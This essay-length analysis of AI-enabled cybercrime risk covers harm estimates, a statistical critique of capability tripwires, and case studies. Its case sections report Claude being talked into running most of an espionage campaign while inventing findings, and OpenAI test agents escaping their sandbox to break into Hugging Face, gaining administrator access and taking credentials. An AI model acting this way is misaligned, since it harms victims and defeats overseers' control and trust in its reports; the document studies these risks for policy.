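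| Cybercrime costs $1 trillion a year | $135.8 billion | 0.7% |
| The model never finishes the simulated attack | $49.9 billion | 2.0% |
| Attacks on large firms succeed 8.4% of the time | $52.4 billion | 1.9% |
| Defenders' AI cancels half the added harm in AT1 and AT2 | $43.1 billion | 2.3% |
| Existing attackers also get the higher success rates | $164 billion | 0.6% |

The central case assumes that AI helps only with the extra attempts. It treats existing phishing gangs as if they wouldn't use the model, so their success rate stays the same. If they did use it, and did as well with it as the newcomers in AT1 to AT3, the added harm would more than double.

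On these numbers, the model's hacking ability affects the harm much less than who has access to it. A model that never finished AISI's range would still add $49.9 billion in expected harm, because the AT1 and AT2 rows don't depend on any test. Moving from vetted customers to free downloads multiplies the harm by about 430, while going from no completed runs to six out of ten raises it by about a third. Access probably matters more than a modest difference in test scores, but both figures come from the authors' guesses.

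The expected harm from public access exceeds $1 billion in every row, and this is the only conclusion Anterola and colleagues state strongly. Every row also uses the assumption that AI increases common attacks by 10% to 20%. For the harm to stay under $1 billion, all the increases would have to be about 68 times smaller. Phishing attempts, for example, could rise by only 0.3%.

The choice of limit matters at least as much. In the central case, a yearly limit of $100 billion (the benchmark GovAI's researchers have used) would allow public access but not downloadable weights. A limit of $200 billion would allow both.

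### A yearly total and a single incident

The $1 billion figure comes from California's SB 53, which applies it to a single incident, not a year's total. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the figure only as an order-of-magnitude reference, since most of their total comes from small attacks that would fall far below the legal threshold.

Only the two AT5 rows in the paper's table have an average loss above $1 billion. In these rows, AI adds 1.2 attempts a year on critical infrastructure, of which 0.2% succeed, and 0.24 attempts a year at national-scale compromise, of which 0.1% succeed. Together, they add about one success every 380 years and account for roughly $10 million of the $67.9 billion. The true chance of a billion-dollar incident would be higher, because an unusually bad attack in another row could also cost that much, but the model can't be used to estimate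 how often that would happen because it uses one average loss per row.

The rows without AI have the opposite problem. They imply six successful attacks on critical infrastructure a year, costing $3 billion each, and more than one national-scale compromise a year, costing $10 billion. Attacks as costly as NotPetya, usually estimated at about $10 billion, would then be routine, which is hard to believe even if many state attacks stay secret.

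A limit for single incidents has to specify a probability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives a suitable form, in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Suppose a regulator allowed the chance of a billion-dollar attack to rise by one percentage point a year. Counting only the AT5 rows, public access would add about 0.26 points, which is within that limit. With the same inputs, the same model would exceed a $1 billion limit on total yearly harm by a factor of 68.

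### A tripwire that one run can set off

Anterola and colleagues also propose a simpler trigger that doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could finish AISI's corporate cyber range, "The Last Ones", within 100 million tokens. They plan higher triggers for finding flaws autonomously and for breaking into hardened targets.

The authors didn't want one lucky run to decide the matter. Their rule therefore requires the lower end of the exact (Clopper–Pearson) confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, with the number of runs fixed in advance. But the lower end is above zero after any success at all. With one completion in *n* runs, the lower end of the 95% interval is:

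1 − 0.975^(1/*n*)

With one completion, the lower end of the confidence interval is 0.25% for ten runs and 0.025% for a hundred. It gets smaller as *n* grows but never reaches zero. With no completions, it is zero. The rule is therefore equivalent to requiring at least one completion, which can be checked without a confidence interval.

Triggering the rule on one completion is statistically sound in one sense, because a model that has genuinely finished once can't have a completion rate of zero. But a model that can finish may still fail every run in a short test. A model that finishes 5% of the time would trigger the rule in 40% of ten-run tests and 99% of hundred-run tests, so a company that wanted to avoid the trigger would propose a short test. Fixing the number of runs in advance stops testers from quitting at a convenient moment, but it doesn't ensure that there are enough runs. Kimi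 K3 finished one run in ten. If its true rate is 10%, a second set of ten runs would have a 35% chance of producing no completions and clearing the model.

A positive minimum rate would deal with this, given enough runs. Suppose the rule required the lower end of the interval to be above 10%. A model would then have to finish at least four of ten runs, and one with a true rate of 30% would do so only 35% of the time. With 50 runs, the same model would have to finish at least ten, which it would do 96% of the time.

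It may make more sense for a safety rule to require the developer to show that the rate is below the minimum. A model would have to fail 36 runs in a row to bring the upper end of the interval under 10%.

The harm calculation could supply the minimum success rate. With public access, the two rows for large firms add $30 billion times the success rate to expected harm, so a success rate of 3.3% adds $1 billion. Showing that a model's success rate was below 3.3% would take 109 runs without a completion, which would cost about $9,300 at the $85 per run that AISI reported for two earlier models. Relating results on the range to real companies is harder. If a model succeeded against defended networks only a tenth as often as on the range, the equivalent minimum on the range would be 33%. The rule would also have to specify the software around the model and what to do with runs in which the model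 cheated.

A shared trigger would still improve on separate ones. In April, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and added safeguards under its framework. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, and the company restricted Mythos Preview voluntarily. Under the proposed rule, both models would have triggered the same obligation.

### The Berkeley proposal

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object to thresholds that treat a model as dangerous just above a line and safe just below it. They found few companies that had put numbers on attackers' gains. The AI company Magic sets its threshold at a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's costs. An early version of OpenAI's framework suggested a doubling of productivity, but OpenAI later dropped that measure.

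Their alternative is a Bayesian network, the kind of diagram SaferAI uses to estimate the harm from particular attacks. The Berkeley network would instead estimate the probability that a model has crossed a threshold, and it would include defences as well as attackers' abilities.

In the phishing example, the nodes on the attackers' side include how well the AI writes, how believable the message is, and who is sending it. The defenders' nodes include email filtering and how fast organisations adapt. Each node has a few possible states, with probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it.

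A small network with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose 30% of phishing emails are expertly written. Filters miss 15% of those and 5% of the ordinary ones, and employees open 30% of the expert emails that reach them and 10% of the ordinary ones. The chance that an employee opens a given phishing email is then 0.3 × 0.15 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 1.7%. If a new model raises the expert share to 80%, the chance rises to 3.7%. If better filters then miss only 5% of expert emails, it falls to 1.3%, below the original 1.7%. An analyst can also reason backwards from an opened email, which in the original case had a 79% chance of being expertly written.

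Evidence for the nodes can come from model tests, crime statistics, studies of employees or expert opinion. The analyst can count an expert's guess as a certain number of observations. If an expert estimates a 30% chance of success and the analyst gives that the weight of ten observations, 20 successes in 40 real trials would move the estimate to (3 + 20) / 50, or 46%.

Some of the available evidence is hard to use. Jackson and colleagues cite a 311% rise in industry counts of phishing attacks between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025, but such counts don't separate AI's effect from that of other changes. They also cite a study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms. This shows what a defender could do, but the network needs an estimate of how many defenders actually do it.

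The published network ends with whether an employee opens a malicious email, which is several steps before a theft and further still from a catastrophe. The authors derive no numerical limit from it. Their example of a threshold is a model that changes attackers' methods enough to outpace defence, or that causes a "rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape". "Dramatic" is no more precise than the company wording they criticise, as they partly concede. They also accept that statistics can't settle how much risk is intolerable, because society has to decide that.

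A network that extended to damage would be much larger. If five nodes with four states each influence one outcome, someone has to supply probabilities for 1,024 combinations. Standard Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, so they can't directly represent attackers and defenders responding to each other. Modellers can add a copy of the network for each month or year, but every copy needs more estimates.

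### Auditable guesses

The strongest argument for calculated limits is that outsiders can test their assumptions. Anyone can change a row in Anterola and colleagues' table and recalculate the limit, as in the variations above. This isn't possible with a company threshold that contains no figures. The calculation also gives auditors specific things to measure, such as how many impostors get through vetting.

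The 1.5% could be mistaken for a measurement. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warned that detailed models can give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. They also noted that models built from a few chosen scenarios tend to give a lower bound on risk, whereas a limit meant to guarantee safety needs an upper bound. The $67.9 billion figure is neither, because it leaves out defenders' use of AI, which biases it upward, as well as existing attackers' gains and the possibility of attacks at machine speed, which bias it downward.

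Other industries set numerical limits on risk. Under American aviation rules, the probability of a failure that prevents a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers can estimate that probability from long records of how known parts fail. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends that AI companies define an acceptable level of risk and use it to help set capability thresholds, but rely mainly on those thresholds when they make decisions. That still seems right, since testers can count how many runs a model completes, and nobody can yet do the same for the crimes it would cause.

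Companies that calculate their own limits also have a reason to choose convenient inputs. Replacing the $500 billion baseline with $100 billion, still within the published confidence interval, would allow five times as much exposure. A regulator or another independent body should therefore fix the baseline and the formula, and someone other than the developer should measure the safeguards. The workshop participants added that an organisation shouldn't audit a developer after providing services to it. No public body yet has the power to enforce a shared limit. Anterola and colleagues note that SB 53 penalises a developer only for breaking its own framework.

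## Checking the measures against real attacks

Anterola and colleagues estimated that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. Estimates of the total yearly cost are too uncertain to reveal an increase of that size, but it should appear in narrower figures: more attacks, faster exploitation of new flaws, more successful attacks by unskilled people, and larger losses. Recent data exist on all of these, but most come from organisations with something to sell or a policy to promote.

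### Signs in the data

CrowdStrike, which sells security software, reported an 89% increase in attacks by "AI-enabled" adversaries, according to *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026). That number can rise even if the total number of attacks doesn't. If a gang that ran 50 attacks a year by hand starts using a chatbot to help with the same 50, all 50 are added to the count. A catalogue run by Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation links 37 group labels to Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its models. Misuse is evidently common, but a list of groups doesn't show how many attacks they carried out or whether they would have attacked without AI.

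The figures on speed are more striking. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by IAPS, an AI policy think tank that wants more federal spending on cyber defence, reports that the average time from the disclosure of a flaw to a working exploit fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours in April 2026. Surnow's *Who Pays?*, published by CSIS, gives 1.5 days for 2026. The fall is large either way, but some of it may come from how the average is calculated. If flaws are grouped by year of disclosure, one disclosed in January 2026 could count in April only if a working exploit appeared within three months, so the average would not yet include slower exploits. That probably can't explain a drop to hours. AI can't explain the whole trend either, because much of the fall came before models were good at writing exploits.

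The best evidence on less skilled attackers is a single case. In early 2026, one person reportedly used AI against nine Mexican government organisations, broke into hundreds of internal servers in under two months, and took hundreds of millions of citizens' records. By headcount, that attacker belongs in one of RAND's two lowest tiers, although the results look more like a team's work. But nobody has published how skilled the person already was, or how many others tried something similar and failed.

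Hinton reports that the FBI put Americans' losses from AI-related cybercrime at $893 million in 2025, about 5% of all the losses reported to the FBI in 2024. The $893 million presumably leaves out losses by victims who never learned that AI was involved, and it predates Mythos Preview, so it can't be used to confirm or refute the $68 billion figure.

Cryptocurrency thefts are easier to count because the transfers are public. North Korean hackers stole a record $2 billion in 2025, including $1.46 billion from one exchange, Bybit, according to *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year* (Gerut, 2026). Two thefts in April 2026 took almost $600 million, and the October theft from Binance took about $6.3 billion. Those three thefts total more than three times the 2025 record, but Binance accounts for 91% of that amount. If Binance's staff had caught the intruders in time, the 2026 total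 would have been lower than the 2025 total.

### The espionage campaign run through Claude

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attempts to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Investigators confirmed that a handful succeeded. The operators had posed as security staff running defensive tests, which persuaded Claude to take part.

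Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, it spent one to four hours finding a flaw, preparing an exploit and using it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack. People also chose the targets and decided which data to take.

If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic also estimated Claude's 80% to 90% share of the work from the speed, volume and pattern of activity it could see, so any human work done outside Claude would be missing from the estimate.

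Tests of complete attacks gave little warning of this. No model completed the attack on AISI's simulated corporate network until seven months later, but AISI's models had to work without human help, while these operators intervened in the important decisions. Claude's false findings are consistent with SaferAI's suggestion that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers, yet the group still broke into several targets. A trial in which professionals supervise several agents at once would have resembled this operation more closely than RAND's trial with less skilled people.

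### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that a system of autonomous agents had broken into part of its network. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own. No human attacker was involved. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym with safeguards switched off to measure its models' full ability. The agents escaped the sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw, inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks, and searched for them.

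METR found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. In all, they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, along with credentials and some internal data.

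Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets. Such tampering could have spread the damage to a great many users. Neither company's account gives a financial cost for the incident, though OpenAI acknowledges "great cost and delays" to its own research from the security work that followed.

Capability tests anticipated this in the sense that the leading models were completing AISI's test network in most attempts that same month. The risk estimates did not, because SaferAI's scenarios assume a human attacker and Anterola and colleagues estimated almost no harm from internal use. A rule tied to OpenAI's top cyber rating would not have helped either, because Astra, the first model to receive that rating, was not involved.

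The clearest warnings were earlier incidents in the same test environment. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. On 5 July responders discovered agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. They shut it down, and cyber tests resumed two days later, the day before the escape began. Counting these near misses would have been more useful here than another test score.

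### The Binance theft

Attackers spent five months preparing the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's own report. In June an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance caught the infection, but the attackers had already learned who that engineer's colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer with a fake job, held several rounds of interviews, and sent a coding test containing malware. On 20 October they used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to reach the systems of two wallet developers, and nine days later they began emptying the wallets.

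The FBI blamed North Korea, as Radcliffe, in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, reports. North Korea denies it.

People disagree about how much AI mattered in the Binance theft. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said after the theft that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). That explanation is convenient for a company whose staff and controls failed. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security experts also believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people, but that doesn't establish what happened in this case. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, security executive Ori Segal argued instead that Binance's own AI tool was the only new element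 and that the other steps needed no AI.

Segal's account fits the published timeline better. Fake recruiters and tampered downloads work without a language model, though one may make them cheaper. The internal tool helped in a different way, because the attackers didn't have to bring any AI of their own. A test of an attacker's model can't measure what the attacker gains from AI already in the victim's network.

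The record of similar thefts was a better warning than any hacking test. With the tail exponents used earlier as illustrations, 1.1 and 1.5, between 11% and 20% of thefts at least as large as Bybit's would reach $6.3 billion. A loss that large was therefore plausible even if AI had made no difference.

### How severe the cases were

| Case | Conduct covered by California's SB 53 | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Share of GovAI's $100 billion benchmark |
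|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage through Claude | Probably not, since people approved the main steps | No sign of it | Unknown |
| Hugging Face | Yes | No sign of it | Probably close to zero |
| Binance | Probably not, since people seem to have run the attack | Yes | About 6% |

None of the three attacks would count as a catastrophe under SB 53. The Hugging Face agents attacked without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, but apparently did little damage. The Binance theft was six times the dollar cut-off, but the law also requires that a frontier model contributed materially by acting largely on its own, and there is no public evidence that one did. None of the attacks comes near OpenAI's definition of severe harm either, since even Binance would have had to lose more than thirty times as much to meet it.

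Even the $6.3 billion figure depends on what counts as a loss. Constantin reports that about $2.85 billion was frozen or intercepted by 3 November, which leaves roughly $3.5 billion. Binance had replenished 98% of the affected assets by 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), so the company bore most of the cost and its customers very little. The damage from the espionage case is the hardest to measure because it depends on what the spies learned and how their government uses it, and Anthropic gives no estimate.

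### Why AI's share is hard to establish

Attackers rarely disclose which tools they used. Hugging Face could tell from the pattern of activity that agents were responsible, but it didn't know which model powered them or who had launched them. OpenAI linked its own agents to the break-in when it found Hugging Face credentials among their files. Without that discovery, the break-in might have been recorded as an AI-enabled attack by unknown criminals.

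An AI company can search its own logs, as Anthropic did, but those logs cover only its own models. An attacker who runs a downloaded model leaves no such log. Known cases will therefore over-represent hosted models, and this bias will grow as downloadable models improve.

Other investigators infer AI use from the quality of the attack. Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) reports that TRM Labs, which sells blockchain forensics, thinks AI helped the April thieves choose their targets and design their exploits, partly because the thefts showed a leap in sophistication. That inference may be right, but it would be circular to then use the same thefts as evidence that AI makes attacks more sophisticated.

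Businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk in the insurer Allianz's annual survey, yet AI isn't among the top 20 causes of loss in claims data. Hinton reports that Allianz thinks AI losses are being recorded under cyber, product liability or directors' liability, and that the confirmed ones are "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". AI losses could also be rare so far. The claims data fit both explanations, and Allianz has a commercial interest because it sells cover against these losses. It is now building a system that records AI as a cause of loss across every type of policy, which might settle the question in a few years. The insurer Coalition has warned that AI attacks could push up claims and premiums, according to Underhill (2026), in *Coalition*, but this is a forecast rather than evidence from claims.

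One of Allianz's cases shows another way AI can add to a loss. A cyber-related outage hit a retailer that relied on AI for forecasting, stock and warehouse work. Staff went back to paper, picked the wrong products and fell behind. Allianz concluded that the retailer's dependence on AI contributed more to the loss than the outage did. An analyst who checked only whether the attackers used AI would record no AI involvement.

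Even perfect records of an attack would leave out the most important comparison, which is how the same attack would have gone without AI. Suppose AI raised the Binance attackers' chance of success from 8% to 10%. AI would then account for a fifth of the 10%, and so for about $1.3 billion of the loss. If AI raised the chance from 2% to 10%, its share would be four-fifths, or $5 billion. The evidence left on Binance's computers could be the same in both cases.

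### What defenders gain, and how fast

The attacks that AI prevents leave even less evidence. The clearest defensive gain so far is in finding software flaws. Large technology companies with access to Mythos found flaws five to ten times as fast as before, and more than 10,000 in total within a month, according to Anthropic figures that Surnow cites. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these figures because it sells the model, and the flaws still have to be fixed on users' computers after they are found.

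Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can study it to find out what was wrong. Until a customer installs the fix, faster exploits mean longer exposure. Suppose fixes come out at random points in a company's update cycle. The average time its machines are open to a working exploit would be:

| Company installs updates | Exploit appears after 23 days | Exploit appears after 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
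| Every 30 days | 0.8 days | 14 days |
| Every 90 days | 25 days | 44 days |

The slower company is worse off in both columns, but the monthly updater loses far more of its protection. Monthly updates were nearly good enough in 2025 but now leave machines exposed for about half of each month. Many operators of industrial equipment update less often than that. IAPS reports that in a 2024 survey of 150 of them by the security company TXOne Networks, only 15% installed patches at least monthly. Nearly half blamed a shortage of staff or expertise, and a similar share feared downtime.

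Users who update slowly raise the risk of a catastrophe as well as their own risk of loss. If 100 million machines run a program and 90% have the fix after three months, 10 million are still vulnerable. GovAI's researchers used 10 million vulnerable machines as the minimum for an exploit that could drive a major worm.

Restricting access to a model protects some defenders but leaves out others. Anthropic widened access to Mythos after two months, but only about 200 organisations then had it, most of them large multinationals. Surnow expects small and foreign firms to suffer the heaviest losses as a result, and proposes that AI companies or trusted third parties scan those firms' networks without giving them the model. IAPS adds that the early participants didn't appear to include the main makers of industrial control equipment. OpenAI's limits on Astra involve the same trade-off.

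Guardrails can also hinder defenders during an attack. When Hugging Face asked hosted models to analyse the intruders' commands, safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model without such controls, and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The lack of controls also makes GLM-5.2 dangerous in an attacker's hands.

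### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

There is no good numerical estimate of the net effect. IAPS and Surnow both expect attackers to gain more than defenders, but neither gives a figure. The closest thing to a measurement is the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, which records only experts' opinions.

Whether AI raises or lowers the total could depend on a small change in defence. If defenders used AI to make every kind of attack 12% less likely to succeed, Anterola and colleagues' total would fall from $568 billion a year back to the original $500 billion. That improvement may be achievable, but nobody has measured whether defenders have achieved it.

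The argument that attackers have the advantage rests mainly on their speed and freedom of action. They need only one flaw that works and can accept many failures. Unlike a hospital patching its scanners, they don't have to worry about breaking the system. IAPS also argues that attackers have stronger incentives to automate.

Defenders have advantages that build up over time. They can examine their own source code before release, and a repaired flaw stays repaired for everyone who updates. They can get legitimate access to the strongest models, sometimes before attackers have anything comparable. AI also makes simulated attacks affordable for organisations that could not pay a team of specialists to test their networks. Anthropic makes a version of this argument and used Claude to analyse the espionage campaign, but it has a commercial reason to make the argument whether or not it is true.

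The disagreement is largely about whether the stock of old flaws shrinks faster than attackers can exploit the ones left unpatched. The defenders' case looks strong for a browser that updates itself, but weak for a water plant with twenty-year-old controllers, some of which will never get a patch. The average loss could therefore fall while the danger to critical infrastructure rises.

### What the absence of a $100 billion attack shows

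No known cyberattack has cost $100 billion. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking the yearly chance of one is either 1% or 10%, with both equally likely. The 28 years from 1998 to 2025 passed without such an attack. The probability of that is 75% (0.99^28) if the yearly chance is 1%, and 5% (0.9^28) if it is 10%. The analyst should now be about 94% confident in the lower figure, at least for the conditions of those years.

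AI may have changed those conditions, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only eight months ago. The probability of eight months without a catastrophe is 99.3% if the yearly chance is now 1%, and 93% if it is 10%. An analyst who considered the two rates equally likely at the announcement would now give the 1% rate a probability of 52%. Reaching 90% would take 23 years without a catastrophe, and the technology would have to stay the same throughout.

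Smaller disasters provide evidence sooner, but still slowly. At least three attacks since the start of 2025 have each cost more than $1 billion (Bybit, Jaguar Land Rover and Binance). If there were no others, the probability of exactly three in two years is 18% at a true rate of one a year and 20% at two a year, so the record so far fits almost equally well with AI having no effect or doubling the rate. Telling those two rates apart with reasonable confidence would take about nine years of data.
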